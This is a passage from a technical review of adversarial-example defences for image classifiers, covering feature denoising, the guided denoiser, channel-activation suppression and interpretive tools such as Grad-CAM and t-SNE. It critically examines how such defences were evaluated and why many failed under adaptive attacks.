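Park and colleagues also measured how far each version's features were from those of the clean image at eight layers of VGG-19. Super-resolution restored early-layer features better than diffusion did but was worse at removing attacks, so ranking the two by their early feature maps would have put the weaker defence first. The measurement may also favour super-resolution, because designers often train these networks to reproduce VGG features.

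### Open-set defence

In *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022) wanted a network that classifies attacked images correctly and flags images from classes absent from its training data. They added a denoising layer after each main block of a ResNet-18. The layer multiplies each channel, and then each location, by a learned weight between 0 and 1. They trained the network on attacked images, alongside a second network that learned from the clean ones.

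The figure shows randomly selected maps from the second residual block, for CIFAR-10 images. Each row shows the same channel number in an undefended ResNet-18, in an earlier version of the defence and in the new one. Random selection is a strength, but channel numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks. Channel 12 might respond to edges in one network and to blue sky in another, so there is no reason to expect a good defence to reproduce the undefended network's map. The useful comparison is with the defended network's own map of the clean image, which the figure doesn't include.

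Shao and colleagues also fed the same attacked images to all the networks in the figure. The noisy maps suggest that the attack targeted the undefended network. If so, the figure shows how the defended network responds to an oblivious attack.

The denoising layer could also make maps look cleaner by shrinking every activation. Suppose an object has an activation of 4 and the wall behind it has a false activation of 1. Multiplying both by 0.25 gives 1 and 0.25. The noise nearly vanishes on a fixed colour scale, but it is still a quarter as strong as the signal, and the next layer can undo the change with weights four times as large.

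Shao and colleagues measured accuracy under attacks on the defended network itself, but used only five PGD steps. On six known classes of CIFAR-10, their defence reached 76.25% accuracy, compared with 72.47% for plain adversarial training and 72.55% for feature denoising. These figures are averages over three choices of classes, with standard deviations above four points. Shao and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

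In their ablation, on one choice of classes, the denoising layer explains little of this. Adding it to the adversarially trained encoder raised accuracy from 69.90% to 70.00%. It helped more in the complete system, where accuracy was 74.14% with the layer and 72.20% without it. The layer also helped to detect unfamiliar classes, but we can't see that from a map of where a channel is active.

The results for single-step attacks look suspicious. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the defended network classified 81.22% of FGSM-attacked images correctly, while an ordinary network classified 56.80% of clean images correctly. An attack shouldn't make images that much easier to classify. A likely explanation is that a one-step perturbation computed from the true label leaves a trace of that label in the image, which the network learned to use during training.

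### A robust first layer

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, changed only the first layer of a network. They enlarged its filters to 15×15 pixels, increased the number of filters to 256, and added max pooling, which replaces each value with the largest in a 5×5 patch. They used no adversarial training for most of their networks. They describe the new layer as a filter for adversarial noise and cite Xie and colleagues for the idea that smoother feature maps make a network more robust.

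Their pictures come from a ResNet-50 trained on TinyImageNet, under attack with a budget of 16/255. Unlike Shao and colleagues, they show clean and attacked maps for both the ordinary and the modified network. The modified network's two maps look nearly the same. Their main accuracy tests, however, use a budget of 1/255. At that budget, the type of modified network in the pictures scored 28.08% under AutoAttack, four points above the ordinary one, but its clean accuracy was almost nine points lower. Its robust accuracy at 16/255 can't be higher than 28.08%, because any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255.

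It is probably close to zero. Suresh and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets, with these accuracies in percent:

| Budget | Ordinary network, AutoAttack | New first layer, PGD | New first layer, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 11.40 | 60.23 | 55.23 |
| 2/255 | 0.06 | 36.79 | 27.12 |
| 4/255 | 0.00 | 11.02 | 2.97 |
| 8/255 | – | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The new layer makes small attacks harder, but it gives no protection at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD. A first-layer map can look almost unchanged at 16/255 because averaging over 225 pixels and then pooling hides fine noise, but the small differences that remain can still grow in later layers.

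Suresh and colleagues also tried to measure denoising. They divided the peak value of the input image by the typical change in the features, so a higher score means less disturbance. Across eight variants of the network, the ranking by this score was nearly the same as the ranking by accuracy under PGD, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is better evidence than the pictures, but the score depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature and doubling the next layer's weights would double the score without changing any predictions.

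### Choosing the maps

In a footnote, Suresh and colleagues say that they selected the maps that "most effectively illustrate our observations", since the two networks have different numbers of channels. They deserve credit for disclosing this, because readers can then give the figure less weight.

Suppose a defence has no effect on feature noise, but retraining changes every map slightly, and one channel in a hundred looks much cleaner by chance. If the channels vary independently, four randomly chosen maps have a 4% chance of including such a channel. A designer who looks through all 256 maps has a 92% chance of finding one. A figure showing that channel would look the same as one for a defence that cleans every channel. Picking the noisiest map from the ordinary network would widen the contrast further.

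The pictured maps, though selected, still show that at least one channel behaves as described, which is a much weaker claim than that the network suppresses noise. A second figure in the same paper is more informative because it shows the first 16 filters of each network, regardless of how they look. The modified network's maps again change little under attack, so cherry-picking is an unlikely explanation for the smoothness. However, the figure covers only one image, and the smoothness did not make the network robust at large budgets.

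### Grad-CAM heat maps

Raw feature maps leave out how much each channel matters to the prediction. Grad-CAM, a common companion picture, adds this information. For a class $c$ with logit $z_c$, it takes the maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer and computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_i}, \qquad M_i = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_i\right)$$

where $i$ runs over the $N$ locations. The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly channel $k$ raises the logit, and $M$ is the heat map, which software then stretches over the photograph. In a network that averages its last maps and applies a linear layer, $\alpha_k$ is just the final layer's weight for that channel, divided by $N$.

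The heat map covers only one class at a time, but the prediction depends on comparing classes. Suppose the evidence for "clock" is all located on the clock and adds up to a logit of 4, while the logit for "heater" is 2. An attack that raises the "heater" logit to 5 changes the prediction but can leave the "clock" heat map unchanged. Plotting software also tends to rescale each heat map to its own maximum, which makes weak evidence look as bright as strong evidence.

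Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, used Grad-CAM to study an attack that paints thin coloured rectangles over about 2% of an image. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.4% of images. In their examples, the heat map lies on the main object before the attack and often moves elsewhere afterwards. But the second heat map is for the new, wrong class, so part of the movement may come from the change of class rather than from the change to the image. Separating the two effects would require heat maps for both classes on both images.

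Adebayo and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checked whether the heat maps changed. They also tested networks trained on random labels. Grad-CAM passed the tests, but some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced much the same picture after the upper layers had been randomised. These methods were acting largely as edge detectors, and their results looked convincing because objects have edges.

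Later researchers questioned how much the tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome depends partly on the task, since the same region can be relevant to both the trained and the randomised network. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that channels with large activations tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomised, so even a faithful heat map may change only a limited amount. They also found that uninformative, noisy maps can score well. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM explains a prediction, and it does not show whether the prediction would survive a stronger attack.

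### t-SNE plots

t-SNE draws many feature vectors as points on a flat page and tries to keep neighbours together. It first converts distances between the feature vectors $h_i$ into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm chooses the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the points on the page until their neighbour probabilities, which fall off more slowly with distance, match the original ones as well as possible.

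Because the widths adapt, multiplying every feature by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. The plot therefore can't show the absolute distance an attack moved the features, and cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters mean little. The plot also varies with the perplexity and the starting positions. Most importantly for robustness, it omits the final layer's decision boundary, so a neat cluster of attacked images may still lie on the wrong side of that boundary.

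Gupta and colleagues used t-SNE to plot penultimate-layer features of clean and attacked images and found the attacked ones more dispersed. They add that t-SNE gives "only a qualitative view", and they base their argument on attack success rates. Shao and colleagues rely more on t-SNE, saying that their plots visually verify better detection of unfamiliar classes under attack. They had also measured detection directly, and the plots agree with those measurements but add little to them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, their method scored 74.5 under PGD, compared with 65.3 for adversarial training and 50 for chance.

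### Requirements for a paired picture

A before-and-after picture could be useful evidence if the researchers chose the images and channels before seeing the maps, for example by drawing 20 of each at random and publishing the random seed. Each channel's clean and attacked maps need the same colour scale. A shared scale can still mislead when comparing networks, so dividing each channel's values by its typical activation on clean images would help.

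The attack has to be adaptive and run separately against each pictured network, at the budget for which the paper reports accuracy. The paper should show the network's prediction next to every attacked map. The baseline needs the same adversarial training and a similar number of parameters, as with the "null" blocks that Xie and colleagues used in their accuracy tests.

Designers could also compare a single defended network's maps for images on which the adaptive attack succeeded with its maps for images on which it failed. This avoids having to match channels across networks. If the maps are equally clean in both groups, their cleanness doesn't explain which images the defence protects.

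## The guided denoiser: measuring how far attacked features move

A year before the feature denoising paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure of how far an attack moves a classifier's features, relative to the size of those features. This number can rank two networks when pictures of their feature maps can't. Liao, Liang and colleagues then trained a second network, a denoiser, to clean attacked images so that the features hardly moved. They left the classifier unchanged, whereas Xie and colleagues built their filters into theirs. The guided denoiser won a public competition in 2017. A few months later, a standard attack on the denoiser and the classifier together reduced their accuracy to 0%.

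### Relative feature change

Liao and colleagues define the perturbation level at layer $l$ as

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the vector of the clean image's features at that layer, $x_p$ is an altered version of the image, and the norm adds up absolute values. If $E_l$ is 0.05, the features have changed by 5% of their total size. Dividing by the size makes layers easier to compare. It also removes a weakness of the denoising score that Suresh and colleagues used, because halving every feature in a layer leaves $E_l$ the same.

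Suppose a clean image has the features (10, 10) at one layer. The next layer computes two features from them: the first minus 0.9 times the second, and the second minus 0.9 times the first.

| Image | First layer | $E_1$ | Second layer | $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (10, 10) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Attacked | (10.5, 9.5) | 0.05 | (1.95, 0.05) | 0.95 |
| Harmless change | (10.5, 10.5) | 0.05 | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.05 |
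| Attacked, then partly cleaned | (10.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | (1.19, 0.81) | 0.19 |

The attack changes the first layer by 5% and the second by 95%. Liao and colleagues call this growth "error amplification". The harmless change is just as large at the first layer but doesn't grow, because it moves both features the same way and the second layer mostly cancels it. A denoiser that removes four-fifths of the attack's effect at the first layer still leaves a 19% change at the second (last row), nearly four times what the harmless change causes there.

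$E_l$ can also rise because its denominator shrinks. In the example, the attack's absolute effect grows only from 1 to 1.9, while the total size of the clean features falls from 20 to 2. A high value in a late layer is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Liao and colleagues used images with random noise as the baseline, and averaged $E_l$ over 30 images attacked with a budget of 16/255. In the top layers, the attacked images' features had moved much further than those of the noisy images.

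### Why cleaner pixels didn't help

The first denoisers were trained to turn an attacked image into a cleaned one, $\hat{x}$, by minimising the pixel error $\|x - \hat{x}\|$ from the original image $x$. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. The other was a U-net, which adds shortcuts that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. The U-net predicted only the noise and subtracted it from the attacked image. The cleaned images then went to Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier.

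| Denoiser | Accuracy, clean | Pixel error, 4/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | Pixel error, 16/255 | Accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 58.3% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 75.3% | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At the smaller budget, the autoencoder's images were about twice as far from the originals as the attacked images were, yet accuracy more than tripled. At the larger budget, the U-net removed over 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder probably raised accuracy by destroying fine detail along with the perturbation. Its pixel error was 0.0360 even on clean images, and it lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. The U-net preserved detail, including enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. For its images, $E_l$ was low near the input but rose from layer to layer,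 and at the top it was close to its value for the attacked images.

The U-net did poorly partly because it subtracted too little. When Liao and colleagues doubled its correction, accuracy rose to 40.7% at 4/255 and 50.8% at 16/255. Which denoiser gave higher accuracy also depended on the attack. When the attack used a different network, Inception v4, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 67.5% with the U-net and 55.9% with the autoencoder. Pixel error was therefore a poor guide to accuracy mainly when the attack targeted the classifier that the denoiser was protecting.

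### Training on features and logits

Liao and colleagues kept the U-net but changed what it learned to minimise:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|$$

This distance is the numerator of $E_l$, with the denoised image in place of the attacked one. During training, the error passes back through the classifier to the denoiser, and only the denoiser's weights change. The layer $l$ is the last convolutional layer in one version and the logits in another, which became the default. A third version drops the feature distance and trains the denoiser to make the classifier give the correct label.

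The training set contained 210,000 attacked images, made from 30,000 photographs with attacks of one to eight steps. The test attacks had one or four steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the denoiser learned to match | Clean | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Last convolutional features | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| True label | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 |

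The logit version was also more accurate than a classifier trained with ensemble adversarial training, a method that adds images made to attack other networks to the training data. That classifier had 69.8% accuracy at 4/255 and 58.0% at 16/255. In the final layer, the logit version reduced $E_l$ to about the level of random noise.

The images from the logit-trained denoiser contained more pixel noise than the attacked images, which doesn't fit the idea of denoising. The denoiser's corrections followed the attacker's perturbation but tended to overshoot it, and they scattered widely. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the perturbation and also adds a helpful perturbation of its own. They suggested calling it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

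The denoiser in the last row of the table learned from true labels and never had to match any features, but it did at least as well as the others on these attacks. Liao and colleagues considered the differences between the three versions insignificant. If so, the improvement came from training the denoiser through the classifier, and keeping features close to their clean values was just one way of doing that.

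The denoiser also worked with a classifier and on classes that it had not been trained on. A version trained with Inception v3 gave a ResNet 71.7% accuracy at an attack budget of 16/255, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser made for the ResNet. Another version had 65.7% accuracy at the same budget on 250 classes absent from its training images. But both tests used the same kinds of attacks as in training.

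The 2017 competition was a broader test, running 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks submitted by participants against defences from 107 teams. The guided denoiser came first with a normalised score of 0.953, ahead of the runner-up's 0.924, and took less than half the time. It averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of those classifiers had already gone through ensemble adversarial training, so the result wasn't due to the denoisers alone.

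### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

The 75.2% and 69.2% come from what the paper calls white-box attacks. The attacker had full access to Inception v3 but computed the perturbations as if there were no denoiser. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these should be called oblivious attacks. The attacks were also weak. According to their supplement, an attacker who still ignored the denoiser but took four steps instead of one lowered the logit version's accuracy at 16/255 from 74.2% to 64.1%.

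A white-box attack has to include the denoiser $D$. This is easy, because $D$ is itself an ordinary neural network. The defended system is $f(D(x))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(f(D(x)), y) = J_D(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_{\hat{x}} L(f(\hat{x}), y), \qquad \hat{x} = D(x)$$

The matrix $J_D$ describes how each pixel of the denoised image depends on each pixel of the input. Standard software computes the whole product automatically, so the attacker can treat the denoiser as a few more layers at the start of the classifier.

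Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the guided denoiser using the code and weights that Liao and colleagues had released. Unmodified PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0%. When they chose target classes, the attack reached the target on every image.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, got the same result with half the perturbation limit, 2/255. Their copy of the defended system had 75% accuracy under the original kind of test and 0% under PGD on the whole system. They use "obscurity" to mean the gap between a model's true worst-case error and the error that a given attack finds.

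The guided denoiser's gradients were informative, so gradient masking wasn't the cause. The original evaluation hadn't used those gradients. Uesato and colleagues point to an earlier result that might have served as a warning. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio tested autoencoders as a defence on handwritten digits and found that the autoencoder and classifier together were more vulnerable to a white-box attack than the classifier alone.

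### Why the small distances didn't carry over

Training had made the feature distance small on average over images from a fixed set of attacks on undefended classifiers. Robustness requires the system to classify correctly at every point of the norm ball, including points those attacks never produce, and the distance can be large at some points even when the average is small. PGD on the whole system searches for the worst case directly, and each step uses the denoiser's response to find changes that it fails to correct or even makes worse.

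At the logits, a small enough feature distance measured on a particular image guarantees that the prediction for that image is unchanged. Suppose a clean image has a logit of 9 for "clock" and 5 for "heater", the next highest. For "heater" to overtake "clock", the two logits must change by at least 4 in total. If the logits of the denoised image differ from the clean ones by less than 4, adding up absolute values over all classes, the prediction is still "clock".

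Any attack that gets a correctly classified image wrong has therefore moved the logits by at least this margin. Athalye and Carlini brought accuracy to 0%, so their attack must have moved the logits this far on every image that the classifier had originally got right. If Liao and colleagues had computed logit distances for images from an attack on the complete system, they would have found large values instead of the small ones in their graph, which could have exposed the weakness. A small change in an earlier layer can still grow in later ones, so distances there offer no such simple guarantee.

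### The dispute over oblivious testing

The term "oblivious" goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of methods for detecting attacked images. Carlini and Wagner place a limited-knowledge attacker between the oblivious and the white-box attacker. This attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but doesn't have its weights.

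Carlini and Wagner included the oblivious attacker as a minimum test that any defence should pass easily. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks. When they attacked the detector as well, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average.

Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, so defences against the weaker black-box attacks are more desirable. This argument has some merit, since a company can keep its weights secret, and a defence that stops most attacks from outside would be useful even if an insider could break it. Uesato and colleagues broke the guided denoiser but still credit it with real progress against black-box attackers.

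Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. Many earlier defences had also withstood oblivious attacks. An attacker without the weights may still know what kind of defence the target uses, as in the limited-knowledge case, so a defence against black-box attackers should at least be tested against an attacker who trains a similar denoiser and attacks that. In Athalye and Carlini's experience, defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too.

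Later results support them on this last point. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, accept that defences of this type aren't robust to white-box attacks and ask whether they at least resist transfer, where the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network. Three of the four had helped to design the guided denoiser. They drew heat maps which suggested that defended networks rely on different parts of an image from ordinary networks, so that a perturbation tuned to an ordinary network often misses. Their remedy was to find one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. To save computation, they approximate this by blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel $W$ before taking its sign:

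$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(W * \nabla_x L(x, y))$$

This formula is the single-step version. The best attack of this type fooled eight defences, including the guided denoiser, 82% of the time on average. Later that year, the same three researchers contributed to the benchmark by Dong, Fu and colleagues, which defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the defence and designs adaptive attacks against it.

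Transfer attacks have improved greatly since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred of them under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of images that each target network misclassified under five of these attacks, computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255.

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Guided denoiser | Adversarially trained network |
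|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (ten plain steps) | 17.7 | 5.9 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 37.4 | 17.9 | 40.6 |
| DIM (random resizing and padding) | 57.1 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 90.8 | 84.7 | 44.8 |
| OPS (random transformations and perturbations) | 98.7 | 98.1 | 60.9 |

The guided denoiser looks far better than adversarial training under the simplest attack, but the adversarially trained network would probably make many of the same errors on clean images. The two are about equal under DIM, and the denoiser does barely better than no defence under OPS. None of these attacks used the denoiser or a copy of it. The best targeted attack on the denoiser, L2T, succeeded on 86.8% of images, compared with 0.2% for the adversarially trained network.

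The denoiser had also failed almost completely in Xie and colleagues' harsher black-box test. The competition result therefore fairly measured how well the denoiser handled the attacks of 2017, but it was a poor guide to how well the denoiser would handle later attacks, even those that didn't take it into account.

### Later denoisers trained on features

Researchers kept using the idea after the white-box failure. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, trained an autoencoder to match pixels and also feature maps from three layers of a separate network, VGG-16. The paper again assumes an attacker who has the classifier but doesn't know about the defence, which Sivamani describes as realistic. Sivamani also argues that the extra network makes the whole system very difficult to attack end to end, but VGG-16 is used only to compute the training loss. In use, an image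 passes through the autoencoder and the classifier, and an attacker can compute gradients through both without VGG-16.

In *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021) changed the distance measure by multiplying each channel's map in the last convolutional layer by the channel's final-layer weight for the predicted class. This addresses one objection to raw feature distances, that a large change in a channel with almost no weight hardly matters. They support the choice with a graph for an undefended VGG-19, in which the distance and the share of fooled images rise together during three kinds of attack.

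That relationship is partly built into the definition. When the predicted class changes, the weights change too, so the distance jumps even if the features have barely moved. Suppose the "dog" logit equals the first feature and the "cat" logit equals the second. An attack that changes the features from (2.00, 1.90) to (1.95, 1.96) moves them only 0.08, but the weighted features go from (2.00, 0) to (0, 1.96), a distance of 2.8.

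Zhou and colleagues generate attacked images by maximising this distance within the budget, then train their denoiser to reduce it. They use a further network to make the cleaned images look natural. Against oblivious attackers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error rate with their denoiser was 12.79% under untargeted PGD and 11.80% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.87% and 45.73% for the guided denoiser, which they retrained for the comparison.

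Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. An attacker who trained a similar denoiser and ran PGD on it caused errors on 56.76% of images. Using 20 steps of PGD and an approximate gradient for the denoiser caused errors on 51.25%. The approximation is unnecessary for a differentiable denoiser and weakens the attack. With the exact gradient of the complete system, PGD raised the error rate to 95.18%, compared with 98.13% for the guided denoiser. Zhou and colleagues write that the protection of such defences is "destroyed" in this scenario, and leave stronger defences to future work.

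The abstract nonetheless describes the method as significantly improving robustness, "especially against unseen adversarial attacks and adaptive attacks". For adaptive attacks, this holds only if the attacker lacks the denoiser's weights or uses an approximate gradient. Zhou and colleagues call their procedure adversarial training, but unlike in the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues, the attack in the training loop maximises the feature distance in the classifier alone. The attack never passes through the denoiser, so the denoiser is never trained on perturbations that exploit its own mistakes.

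## Channel suppression: counting which channels an attack switches on

Liao and colleagues' distance adds up the changes across a whole layer, so it doesn't show which channels changed. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) counted the channels that an attack switches on. They found that attacked images activate channels that clean images of the same class rarely use, and built a module to turn those channels down. Networks with the module looked more robust in their tests, but later that year other researchers attacked the module directly and found these networks slightly less robust than networks without it.

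### Activation magnitude and activation frequency

Bai and colleagues studied the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 512 channels. They first averaged each channel's map $f_k$ over its $H \times W$ locations:

$$\hat{f}_k = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{W} f_k(i,j)$$

A channel's activation magnitude is the mean of $\hat{f}_k$ over many images. A channel is active in an image if $\hat{f}_k$ is more than 1% of the largest value among all 512 channels, and its activation frequency is the number of images in which it is active. Bai and colleagues counted frequencies for one class at a time.

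For example, a layer might have four channels and process three photographs of dogs. If the largest activation for each image is 2, the threshold is 0.02.

| Channel | Clean images | Magnitude | Frequency | Attacked images | Magnitude | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 3 | 2, 1.4, 0.01 | 1.14 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.01, 0.4 | 0.34 | 2 | 0.7, 2, 0.8 | 1.17 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0.01, 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 2 | 0.97 | 3 |
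| 4 | 0.01, 0.03, 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.11 | 3 |

The attack switches on channels 3 and 4, which clean dog images hardly activate, and switches off channel 1 in one image. The activation frequencies become more even, and the sum of the four magnitudes rises from 2.35 to 3.38.

Bai and colleagues found both effects in normally trained networks. Adversarial training closed most of the gap in magnitude, mainly by lowering the activations of attacked images. It also narrowed the gap in frequency, but attacked images still activated many channels that clean images seldom did, roughly those ranked 350th to 500th by how often clean images activate them. Bai and colleagues call these channels redundant and assume that they contribute little to recognising the class. They saw a similar remaining gap on ImageNet when they compared 5,900 photographs of dogs with attacked copies in a public,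 adversarially trained ResNet-152.

Counting ignores how strong an activation is. In the table, an activation of 0.03 in channel 4 counts as much as an activation of 2 in channel 1. The threshold also rises and falls with the largest activation. If channel 1 rose from 2 to 10, the threshold would rise to 0.1, and channel 4 would no longer count, even though its activation had not changed.

### The criterion

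Because of this moving threshold, Bai and colleagues advise against comparing frequencies between networks. Within one network, they argue, robustness is better when the frequencies for attacked images are closer to those for clean images. By better robustness they mean that accuracy under attack is closer to clean accuracy. They then compared the size of this gap in frequencies across their own network and other defences, including k-winners-take-all and prototype conformity, and found that their network had the smallest gap. This is still a comparison between networks, since each gap depends on its own network's threshold.

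If an attack can't change the features, the activation frequencies match and the predictions stay the same. But the frequencies can also match when the predictions change. In the earlier example of a two-feature classifier, a small shift changed the prediction from dog to cat while both features stayed active. A small gap in frequencies may also mean only that the attack was weak.

### How the suppression module works

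The module, called channel-wise activation suppressing or CAS, contains a small linear classifier. It reads the averaged activations $\hat{f}$ and predicts the class of the image. For each class $c$ it has a list of weights $M_c$, one per channel, which Bai and colleagues treat as the importance of each channel to that class. The module multiplies every channel's map by the corresponding weight and passes the result to the next layer:

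$$\tilde{f} = \begin{cases} f \otimes M_y & \text{in training} \\ f \otimes M_{\hat{y}} & \text{in use} \end{cases}$$

During training, the module uses the weights of the true class $y$. At test time the true class is unknown, so the module uses the weights of the class it predicts, $\hat{y}$. The training loss is the network's usual loss plus $\beta$ times the module's loss, where $\beta$ is a constant.

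The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network for giving different outputs on the clean and attacked copies of an image. C&W here is PGD with a loss that compares the correct logit with the highest wrong one.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 |
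| The same, with CAS | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 |
| TRADES | 83.50 | 63.68 | 52.80 | 50.90 |
| The same, with CAS | 85.83 | 65.21 | 55.99 | 67.17 |

CAS improved every figure, including clean accuracy. When Bai and colleagues kept the extra classifier but left out the multiplication, accuracy under PGD was 44.20%, so the classifier alone doesn't explain the gain.

In the last row, however, single-step FGSM did more damage than C&W, which takes many steps. Athalye and colleagues list this as a symptom of gradient masking. Bai and colleagues attribute the high C&W accuracy to wider margins between classes, which make attacks of this kind harder. But the same network's accuracy was 48.38% under AutoAttack, nearly 19 points lower than under C&W and only 0.92 points higher than that of TRADES without the module.

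Bai and colleagues took the module into account when they attacked their networks, using PGD to maximise the sum of the final loss and the module's loss. They also tried an attack called Margin Decomposition, which left 49.56% accuracy when it used this sum. It was stronger when it used the module's loss alone and ignored the network's final output, leaving 46.27%.

### Attacking the module's own prediction

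Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, let the attacker decide how much weight to give the module. Their attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta} \, \ell_{\text{final}} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta} \, \ell_{\text{module}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{module}}$ is the average loss of the modules if there are several. At $\beta = 0$ the attacker ignores the modules, and as $\beta$ grows the attacker ignores the final output. Yan and colleagues tried seven values, attacked each module separately as well, and reported the lowest accuracy. The table shows their results for 100 steps of PGD on ResNet-18 networks with two modules each. The last column is for their own replacement for CAS, called CIFS.

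| What the attack targets | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only ($\beta = 0$) | 88.24 | 49.94 |
| Both, $\beta = 0.1$ | 62.40 | 49.42 |
| Both, $\beta = 1$ | 56.02 | 48.74 |
| Both, $\beta = 2$ | 50.62 | 48.79 |
| Both, $\beta = 10$ | 47.70 | 48.70 |
| Both modules, not the final output | 46.55 | 48.82 |
| First module only | 43.22 | 52.82 |
| Second module only | 87.72 | 50.03 |

The same network without any module had 44.72% accuracy. A tester who stopped at $\beta = 2$ would have concluded that CAS raised accuracy by nearly six points. Under the strongest attack, which targeted only the first module, CAS lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

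The network had 42.70% accuracy under AutoAttack with CAS and 44.00% without it. Yan and colleagues used two of AutoAttack's components on 2,000 images, so the difference is 26 images. Accuracy was also slightly lower with CAS on a larger network (46.55% against 47.20%) and on SVHN (39.30% against 40.60%). CAS fairly clearly didn't help in these tests, though it is less clear that it did harm.

### Why accuracy above the clean level is a warning

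The 88.24% in the first row is higher than the network's accuracy on clean images, 86.73%. Real robustness can't explain this, because the norm ball around an image includes the image itself, so an attacker can always hold accuracy to 86.73% by changing nothing. This attack did worse than changing nothing, correcting about 150 more errors than it caused over the 10,000 test images.

The design of CAS suggests how this could happen. During training, the module multiplies the features by the weights of the true class, which gives later layers a strong hint about the right answer that they can learn to follow. At test time, the module uses the weights of the class it predicts instead, so an attacker needs to change that prediction to fool the network. The module predicts the class with the highest score, and a tiny change to the pixels almost never changes which class that is. The gradient of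 the final loss therefore contains no information about how to change the module's prediction.

A network with two features and two classes shows the effect. The module's weights are (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "cat", so its scores are $f_1 - f_2$ and $f_2 - f_1$ respectively. The final layer uses the two multiplied features as the logits for "dog" and "cat". The attacker can move each feature by up to 0.6.

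| Image of a dog | Features | Module's scores (dog, cat) | Final logits (dog, cat) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3.0, 2.0) | 1.0, −1.0 | 3.0, −2.0 | dog |
| After attack on the final loss | (2.4, 1.4) | 1.0, −1.0 | 2.4, −1.4 | dog |
| After attack on the module's loss | (2.4, 2.6) | −0.2, 0.2 | −2.4, 2.6 | cat |

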